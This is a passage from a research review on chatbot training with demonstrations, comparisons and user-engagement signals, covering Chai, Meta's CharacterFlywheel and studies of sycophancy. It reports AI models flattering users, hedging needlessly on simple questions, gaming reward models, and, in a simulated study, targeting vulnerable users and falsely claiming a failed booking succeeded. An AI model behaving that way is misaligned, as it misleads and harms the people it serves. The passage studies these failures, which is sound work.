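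After its annotators stopped writing demonstrations, Llama 2 continued to learn by imitation, but a model wrote the examples and the developers used human comparisons to select them. In this method, called rejection sampling, the developers fine-tuned the largest model on its own highest-scoring answers. It works like the reward-based learning in the FITS study. The developers also fine-tuned the smaller models on the largest model's selected answers. The first four RLHF versions used only rejection sampling, and the developers added PPO afterwards. At first, each round used only answers from the previous version, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed such problems.

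### When the same people teach and judge

Many of these results are open to the objection that the same group of people both trained and judged the models. InstructGPT learned what OpenAI's contractors preferred, and contractors from the same team then judged whether it was better. Anthropic's crowdworkers also did both. In such a test, a model trained on the group's choices has an advantage over one trained only on demonstrations, even if other people would see no improvement.

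Ouyang and colleagues tested this with contractors who had produced none of the training data. These held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, and they ranked the models similarly overall.

The researchers ran a more precise test on the reward model. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups, and predicted those of the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. The model therefore kept about seven-eighths of its advantage over random guessing, which would score 50%, when predicting the choices of new people. The original contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

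This is good evidence that the model did not just learn the tastes of particular individuals. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because the held-out raters came from the same companies as the original contractors. Those contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what a customer wanted.

OpenAI's instructions also influenced the ratings. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as by saying that nobody could accurately predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward admissions of uncertainty. New raters with similar instructions might reward the same habit, so a test with held-out raters might not reveal it.

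Tests that don't involve raters avoid this problem, but they usually measure something else. InstructGPT did get worse at reading comprehension and translation, but those results are little evidence of whether it wrote better emails.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with limited money has to decide how many demonstrations and how many comparisons to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples per task and devoted all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of them to SFT. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO after SFT.

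The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school maths problems. For most of the experiments, the researchers counted every example as equally expensive. They also collected some actual prices:

| Source of the data | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4o | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |

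The human prices come from two separate studies. Raghavendra and colleagues summarise them as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures imply that a demonstration costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a comparison. If so, writing is not much more expensive than choosing, at least for short answers.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more, a larger share of comparisons usually worked best, often about three for every demonstration. On summaries, helpfulness and maths, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three-quarters of them demonstrations. If a demonstration costs $1.00 and a comparison $0.67, the smaller dataset would cost about $3,800 and the larger one about $18,400.

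Using no demonstrations worked badly, particularly in maths. Llama often answered maths problems with a single number or phrase. DPO on 10,000 comparisons made its answers longer, but they tended to ramble and were little more accurate. Replacing 1,000 of the comparisons with demonstrations taught it to work in steps. Starting with SFT on under 10% of the training data improved maths results by 15 to 20%. The benefit was more gradual for following instructions, where the desired replies are closer to what the model already writes.

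The researchers explain that DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and that a little SFT first brings the starting point closer to the desired style. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, also helped slightly with maths.

Raghavendra and colleagues then repeated the analysis for maths and instruction following, with price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Most of a large budget was still better spent on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper. In maths, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

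The helpfulness task is the closest to chat. Its test used 500 prompts from Anthropic's conversation data, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's reply was more helpful and harmless than the one in the dataset. But the models learned from single exchanges, and nobody tested whether a user would enjoy a longer conversation.

The prices are also hard to apply because of how the helpfulness data were built. The researchers took prompts with several rated replies and used the highest-rated reply as a demonstration, or paired the highest- and lowest-rated replies as a comparison. The demonstrations had therefore already been selected for quality, which would cost extra, and the comparisons had clearer winners than two random drafts would. A developer who pays people to write replies and compare ordinary drafts might find a different best split between demonstrations and comparisons.

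Diamante's method avoids part of the choice, because each rewritten draft provides both kinds of feedback for one payment. *Balancing the Budget* doesn't test such data. It never uses the same prompt for both kinds of feedback, because doing so gave poorer results in early experiments. This may be a concern for Diamante, where both kinds come from the same conversations, although Lu and colleagues trained on them together rather than one after the other.

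### Who writes and judges in 2026

At the prices above, a demonstration from GPT-4o cost roughly 200 to 400 times less than one from a person, and a comparison cost about 600 times less. These savings help explain the growing use of model-written training data described in the survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues.

The maths data in *Balancing the Budget* are an example of training data made without human writers or judges. GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept the ones with the right final answer as demonstrations. For the comparisons, a Llama model wrote the solutions and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5. The human contribution was the scoring rubric, which defined what counts as good and gave 4 to a correct solution in the wrong format and 3 to a wrong solution in the right format.

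A rubric for conversation could require, for instance, that a reply be warm, give sound advice and not flatter the user. But the AI judge would have to decide for itself what counts as warm, with no reference answers to reveal its mistakes, so its scores would still need checking against people's choices.

Computers can check many more of the results when assistants write code or search the web. Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes an open-weight model built for coding, reasoning and using software tools. Its later training still includes SFT, but during reinforcement learning Beam generated over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, about 400 times as many as the 256,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used for each InstructGPT model. Having people judge all those attempts at $0.67 each would cost over $67 million.

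Reflection found that Beam's abilities kept improving with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. It avoided over-optimization, perhaps partly because a test that runs a program is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. A chatbot's developer can't count on the same steady improvement, because no program can test whether a joke is funny.

Reflection also uses on-policy distillation to merge specialised expert models into one. The model being trained writes a reply, and an expert model assigns a probability to each token. The model being trained still learns by imitation, but from corrections to its own text, which should reduce the compounding errors that come with ordinary demonstrations.

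People still take part in testing. Before releasing Beam, Reflection had both people and automated systems try to provoke bad behaviour from it. For ordinary replies, Llama 3's mixture of choices and edits from 2024 remains the clearest recent example of paid human feedback. Such feedback makes most sense where the developer wants to measure a person's opinion.

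## Engagement measured on real users

In most of the tests so far, paid raters judged replies. Few organisations run a popular chat app and publish their A/B tests, so most of the evidence on real users comes from Chai Research and Meta.

### Chai: learning from whether people stay

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used the app's conversations to train reward models without paying anyone to judge replies.

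They labelled each reply by what the user did afterwards. They trained one reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third to predict whether both would happen. Such labels are often wrong about a single reply, since people also leave for reasons unrelated to it. But the labels cost nothing, and Chai had 50 million partial conversations to draw on.

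The chat model was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue datasets made it bland. They did not train it further. It generated four replies to each message, and a reward model with only 124 million parameters picked the one to send (best-of-4 sampling).

In the main A/B test, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users, at least 10,000 per group, to a chatbot with one of the three reward models or to the same chatbot without one. Retention is the share of users in a group who chatted on the 30th day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

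| The reward model predicts that the user | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users normally remained after a month, a gain of 30.3% would raise that to about 13%. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the combined signal may be no better than the second one alone.

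In the first two rows, predicting whether users would continue the conversation lengthened conversations far more, but predicting whether they would accept the reply brought back about twice as many extra users. Conversation length may therefore be a poor guide to whether users return. A chatbot can probably get one more message by ending on a question, and a user who has to keep asking for new replies may finish the conversation but never open the app again.

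The gain in retention grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of days. Irvine and colleagues took this as a sign of exponential decay, but a power law fits it better. If retention falls as t^(−γ) with the ordinary chatbot and as t^(−γ+δ) with the reward model, the ratio between them is

$$t^{\delta} \approx 1 + \delta \ln t.$$

A later Chai paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), does use a power law for engagement. A 30.3% gain on day 30 implies a δ of about 0.08, which would give a gain of only 16% on day 7. A one-week test could therefore miss about half of the day-30 gain.

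More data helped more than a larger reward model. Ten times as many labelled replies added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added 5.0. Delaying every reply by one second made conversations 3% shorter, so the time needed to generate and score candidate replies limits how many a system can use.

Users' explicit ratings worked less well than their behaviour. Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. A model that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems more useful than looking for perfect ones.

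### Different training examples or a reward model

One of Chai's experiments on live users comes close to comparing imitation with feedback. Irvine and colleagues tested Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J fine-tuned on different text, against their own chatbot, with and without a reward model.

| Chat model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's GPT-J | baseline | +36.9% |
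| Pygmalion | +16.4% | +54.3% |

The figures are changes in conversation length. Fitting all three together, the researchers estimated that switching to Pygmalion added 16.7% and the reward model added 37.2%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the two, so better examples and better selection seem to help in different ways.

But 16.7% is the effect of replacing one set of examples with another, since both chatbots had learned by imitation and nobody tested GPT-J without fine-tuning. The examples in Chai's own version were also passages from novels, not replies that annotators had written for a chatbot. The reward model learned from behavioural signals, so the experiment doesn't test preference comparisons either. Chai's month-long test also showed that conversation length is a poor guide to whether people come back.

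### Votes and replies on Reddit

A reward model can predict behavioural labels partly from the topic, a weakness they share with the ratings in the FITS study. Three years before Chai, Microsoft researchers dealt with a similar problem using readers' reactions to Reddit comments. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained a family of models called DialogRPT on 133 million pairs of replies to predict which reply had received more upvotes, more direct answers or a longer chain of answers.

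Raw counts would have been misleading, because early comments and comments in busy forums get more attention whatever their quality. The researchers therefore compared two replies only if they answered the same comment, were posted within an hour of each other, and drew clearly different reactions. They trained DialogRPT on these comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model.

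DialogRPT picked the response with more direct replies 75.2% of the time, the one with the longer chain of replies 69.5% of the time, and the one with more upvotes 68.3% of the time. Picking the response to which a dialogue model assigned a higher probability was right between 48.8% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The researchers then asked five judges to choose one reply from each of 1,000 machine-written pairs. The three predictions, combined with a score for how human a reply sounded, matched these choices 79.2% of the time. Without that score, accuracy was only 62.9%, probably because DialogRPT was trained to rank people's comments, which contain few of the mistakes that chatbots make.

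In the best combination, predicted upvotes had a weight of 1.0, a long chain of answers 0.48, and many direct answers −0.50. The last weight may be negative because a question to "anyone" attracts many answers on a forum but is odd in a conversation between two people. It may also be partly a statistical accident, since the number of direct answers and the length of the chain are strongly correlated.

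### What each signal encourages

The choice of signal also affects how a chatbot behaves. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million BlenderBot replies from conversations with the public. For each of several signals, they trained a classifier to predict the user's reaction, had BlenderBot write 20 replies, and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

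Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the ordinary BlenderBot's. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. Net preference in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Signal the classifier predicts | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
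| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user sounds positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The last two signals also required the user's message to have at least five words. Selecting replies likely to get any answer produced the most controversial chatbot, and crowdworkers liked it no better than the original. Pang and colleagues suspect it provoked people into responding. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies and made the chatbot more popular. These percentages appear to come from about 200 replies per version, so the rise in controversial replies could be due to chance, but the fall is harder to explain that way.

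The signal with the worst result in Pang and colleagues' study is similar to the one that lengthened Chai's conversations by 23.6%. The results don't contradict each other, because Chai measured users' behavior rather than raters' opinions, and people may well answer a reply they dislike. Long conversations can also accompany harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it examined, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message.

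*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with speech. A robot in a Japanese shopping mall adjusted how fast and how fully it talked during more than 1,400 encounters. It came to favour different ways of speaking depending on whether the reward was a high rating from the visitor, a proper goodbye, or a conversation of at least two turns.

### How Meta built CharacterFlywheel

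The largest published set of live tests comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, which started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta developed the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and the other eight between then and March 2025.

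Meta had behavioural signals from millions of users but relied mainly on paid annotators, because it could control the quality of their judgements. Each new version went through these steps:

1. Annotators read real conversations or chatted with a character themselves. They picked the more engaging of two replies and rewrote poor ones.
2. Their choices trained a reward model. The researchers first removed pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to judge by these.
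3. Existing chat models wrote several replies to users' messages. The reward model picked the best one, which became an example for SFT if its score was high enough.
4. SFT trained Llama on these examples, together with data for safety, images and general skills.
5. A short round of DPO fixed urgent problems of safety and style.
6. Reinforcement learning trained the model to earn higher scores from the reward model.
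7. An A/B test on users compared the result with the version then in use.

The annotators therefore gave both comparisons and demonstrations, as Diamante's did, but a model wrote most of the everyday chat examples for SFT, and the reward model selected them. The annotators' rewrites may have helped characters stay in their roles. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators' labels and edits, but other parts of the training also changed over the same period.

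For reinforcement learning, the researchers first used online DPO and later switched to a version of GRPO, an algorithm that scores several replies to the same message and learns from all of them. In an A/B test, the switch raised engagement breadth, the first of Meta's two main measures, by 1.5%. Training on recent conversations with the latest model instead of older conversations had a larger effect, raising engagement depth, the second measure, by 10.6%.

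### Eight tests on the public

Each A/B test lasted a week, with typically 10% of traffic going to the new version and 10% to the old one. Breadth measures how regularly people use the characters, and depth measures how much they use them:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

Here n is the number of users in the group, and Ȳ_i is the share of days user i was active. S_i is the user's total activity, such as the number of messages sent, and A_i is 1 if the user was active at all and 0 otherwise.

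Depth can fall even when nobody chats less. If 40 of 100 users send ten messages each, and ten more users start sending two each after a new version is released, the average among active users drops from 10 to 8.4 even though the total rises. The two measures should therefore be read together.

The table lists the eight public versions in order of their reward-model win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Nie and colleagues calculated this rate separately for messages from the public and for chats with annotators and staff.

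| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| V9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| V15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |
| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| V10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |

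Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. That count is correct for breadth and depth separately, but only six versions improved both. The best results, 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth, came from different versions.

Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 introduced pictures on request, and when tested on its own, this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as V9 gained in total. In V10, characters began sending pictures without being asked, which the researchers call the main reason for that version's gain. The largest improvements came later, in V11, V13 and V14.

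The training also made the model worse at some other tasks. V7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a hard maths test, while the Llama model it was built from solved 68.0%. This drop matters little for a chatbot that plays fictional characters, but would matter more for a general assistant.

### How accurate the reward model was

By the end of 2024, the reward model agreed with annotators on 74.6% of pairs from recorded conversations and 65.0% of pairs from live chats. It was much less accurate on new data. The version trained on data up to November predicted 61.9% of December's choices for recorded conversations and 54.6% for live chats, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases. Adding the December data raised these figures to 74.2% and 66.9%. A reward model whose accuracy on new data falls this quickly needs a constant supply of new comparisons, which is consistent with the benefit of training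 on recent conversations.

Disagreement between annotators obscured the reward model's improvement. Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs and trained the model on one randomly chosen judgement for each. Training raised its accuracy against single judgements only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but on pairs where all three people agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Training only on the unanimous pairs gave almost the same result, 70.9%. So for a subjective quality like engagingness, it seems more worthwhile to pay for repeated judgements in the test data than in the training data.

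Scores for different conversations were not comparable either, as expected of a model trained only on comparisons within a conversation. Long conversations received lower scores. When the researchers selected low-scoring messages for extra training, romantic role-play appeared four times as often as it should have. They switched to selecting messages for which the scores of several possible replies varied widely.

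### The V12 failure

V12 had the highest win rate with messages from the public, but the worst result when the public used it. Breadth hardly changed, so an influx of casual users can't explain the fall in depth. People who used the characters seem to have used them less. The 95% confidence interval for the change in depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the fall was probably real but may have been small.

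Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimization. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The clearest warning came from internal chats, where the reward model rated the previous version higher most of the time.

They concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, but their results don't support so precise a limit. The largest gains in breadth came from V11, with a win rate of 66.5%, and V14, which came after the failure and reached 68.1%. In the table, breadth tends to rise with the win rate up to V14 and then collapses at V12. The experiments with a gold reward model found the same rise and fall, but one failure among eight versions is too little evidence to locate the peak.

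The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. V12 had the largest gap, at 27 points, followed by V14 at 11. A high score on only one kind of conversation suggests that the model has learned the peculiarities of that data rather than improved overall.

Correcting the reward model doesn't always remove an unwanted behavior, because a chat model also copies the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a reply, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

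### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

Meta also trained models to predict whether users would continue within ten minutes, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, send a heart, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless decided against using them as direct rewards, for four reasons:

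- **Late reactions.** Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer and ignore the question that made it possible. A chatbot trained on this signal would stop asking whether the cat is long-haired and give a long answer at once.
- **Goodbyes.** Many reactions come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- **Topics.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so the model can predict a reaction from the topic.
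- **Earlier replies.** A user who is already happy tends to react well to whatever comes next, and the model picks up on the mood instead of the quality of the last reply.

The predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up served only as additional scores for selecting SFT examples. A bias in these predictions can do less damage there than in reinforcement learning, which optimizes much harder for high scores.

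Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), did use a user signal directly in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who sent more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week or two later. They combined the heart score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two weights for the heart score on the public.

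| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users send hearts for only about one reply in a thousand, so a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The assistant became more cheerful, but it also learned that people send hearts when they say goodbye, which is the bias toward goodbyes that Nie and colleagues describe. With the higher weight, it sometimes answered unclear messages by repeatedly wishing the user a good day. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on a signal associated with returning users can therefore lead a chatbot to end the conversation. The test measured hearts, so it is unclear whether more people came back.

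### Demonstrations or comparisons on their own

CharacterFlywheel's gains can't be divided between demonstrations and comparisons. No group of users received a version trained on demonstrations alone, and even the SFT stage depended on comparisons, because the reward model had selected many of the SFT examples. To separate the two, Meta could have fine-tuned one version only on the annotators' rewrites, trained another on their comparisons as well, and given both to the public for a week.

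Reinforcement learning also optimised single replies. The researchers kept the earlier conversation fixed, had the model write the next message, and scored only that message. A reply that leaves the user with nothing to say could receive the highest score, but depth and breadth depend on whole conversations and on whether people return. Nie and colleagues list training over several turns among their unsolved problems.

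At least one live test has measured the effect of demonstrations alone, in the fantasy game where Shuster and colleagues trained chatbots on players' messages. After each short conversation, players could start another or leave, and between 68% and 75% continued, depending on the chatbot. Adding about 51,000 players' messages to the training data raised this rate by 1.3 ± 0.7 percentage points. Two technical changes each raised it more. Training the chatbot not to repeat earlier lines added 2.6 points, and steering it away from generic replies added 2.5.

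A chatbot about seven times larger lowered the rate by 3.2 points. In a separate test, crowdworkers found that it contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often than the small one, but they marked 5.3% of its lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the small one's. Players seem to tolerate mistakes more readily than dull lines. All these chatbots picked their lines from a fixed collection, so the results may not carry over to models that write their own.

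For comparisons, the closest equivalent is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study with recruited participants that invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The researchers had used ratings from the original 1,500 participants to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The returning participants chatted with this model and three others without knowing which was which, and they preferred it to the same Llama without the extra training. A version tailored to each person's own ratings did only slightly better.

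Both fine-tuned versions also wrote longer replies and flattered people more, which may explain part of their appeal. Llama was trained on demonstrations and comparisons before the study, so the test shows the effect of adding more comparisons. The participants were paid and had to talk with all four models for at least two minutes. Nobody measured whether they would have come back the next day.

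## Honesty, safety and flattery under each kind of feedback

The chatbots that people preferred in the PRISM-X study also flattered them more. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them when the facts don't justify it. For example, a cat owner might write, "I give my cat garlic to keep fleas away, and it's working." Garlic is poisonous to cats, but praise for the remedy is more pleasant to read than a warning to stop. If raters or users choose the praise, training on their choices could make the chatbot more popular but its advice worse.

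### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it.

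To find out whether raters encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A simple model then predicted the rater's choice from these features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and α_i is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

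Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Some of this may be because it favored longer replies, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the crowdworkers had no internet access and the flattering replies were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

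### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Even a small preference for flattery among raters can make a model flatter much more often after training. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the reply that praises the owner for using garlic. The Bradley-Terry gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the RLHF formula multiplies the odds of praise by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that praised the owner 20% of the time before RLHF would then do so about 65% of the time.

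Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p, ideal RLHF changes that probability by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where m_1 is the average of e^{r/β} over replies that agree, m_0 is the average over replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. In the garlic example, p is 0.2, m_1 is 7.4, m_0 is 1 and Z is 2.3, which gives the rise of 45 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never agrees with the false belief. Good demonstrations before RLHF can therefore leave less flattery for comparisons to amplify.

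Even if raters prefer the flattering reply in most pairs, the average score can still favour corrections, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, if raters choose the flattering reply 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds add up to 9 × 0.20 − 4.60, or about −2.8, which favours corrections. Asking several people to judge the same pair would help to reveal these differences in strength.

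The researchers also measured how often public reward models score flattery above correction. For each question in which the user was mistaken, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The replies that agreed had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made a model more flattering on these questions and less flattering on the rest, as the theory predicts.

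Shapira and colleagues suggest that the problem may be worse when the person who writes a message also rates the replies. Someone who believes garlic gets rid of fleas may reward a chatbot for agreeing, while an independent rater might know it doesn't. They have not tested this, but if true, it would be a concern for any system trained on users' own ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used such ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

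According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may also have contributed in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results for versions with only one of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

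OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

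According to Nie and colleagues, Meta's CharacterFlywheel team relied mainly on annotators' choices because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The GPT-4o case adds a more basic problem with user feedback. An A/B test that measures whether users like a chatbot can't detect flattery, because flattery makes users like the chatbot.

### Learning which users to mislead

A chatbot could also learn to flatter only the people who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, because experimenting on real ones would have been unethical. Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training, was repeatedly trained on the users' positive and negative ratings and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or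 violence. It also falsely claimed to have booked a ticket when the booking system had failed, because users tended to rate an honest error message badly.

In the simulated therapy conversations, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because it behaved well with 98% of users, an average over all conversations would hardly change. The model scored no differently from the original on public tests for flattery and toxic language.

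The users were language models instructed to give exploitable feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often this would happen with real people. It does show that a small group's ratings can shape how a model treats that group. Paid raters offer some protection, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply and can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. This protection is weaker when raters hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

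### How much flattery comes from comparisons?

Two studies from late 2026 challenge the idea that human comparisons are the main cause of flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model grade how agreeable each reply was in three sets of human comparisons, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

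| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters' preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right, except in Chatbot Arena. There, it rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. Who rates the replies and what they are asked to judge therefore seem to matter a lot.

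A modest preference is also enough to cause problems, as the garlic example shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a reward model might learn from many valid claims that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with invalid claims too.

In the second study, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each training stage to see when flattery appears. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinions, or flattered someone who asked for advice.

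| Test | Model | Original | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
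| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

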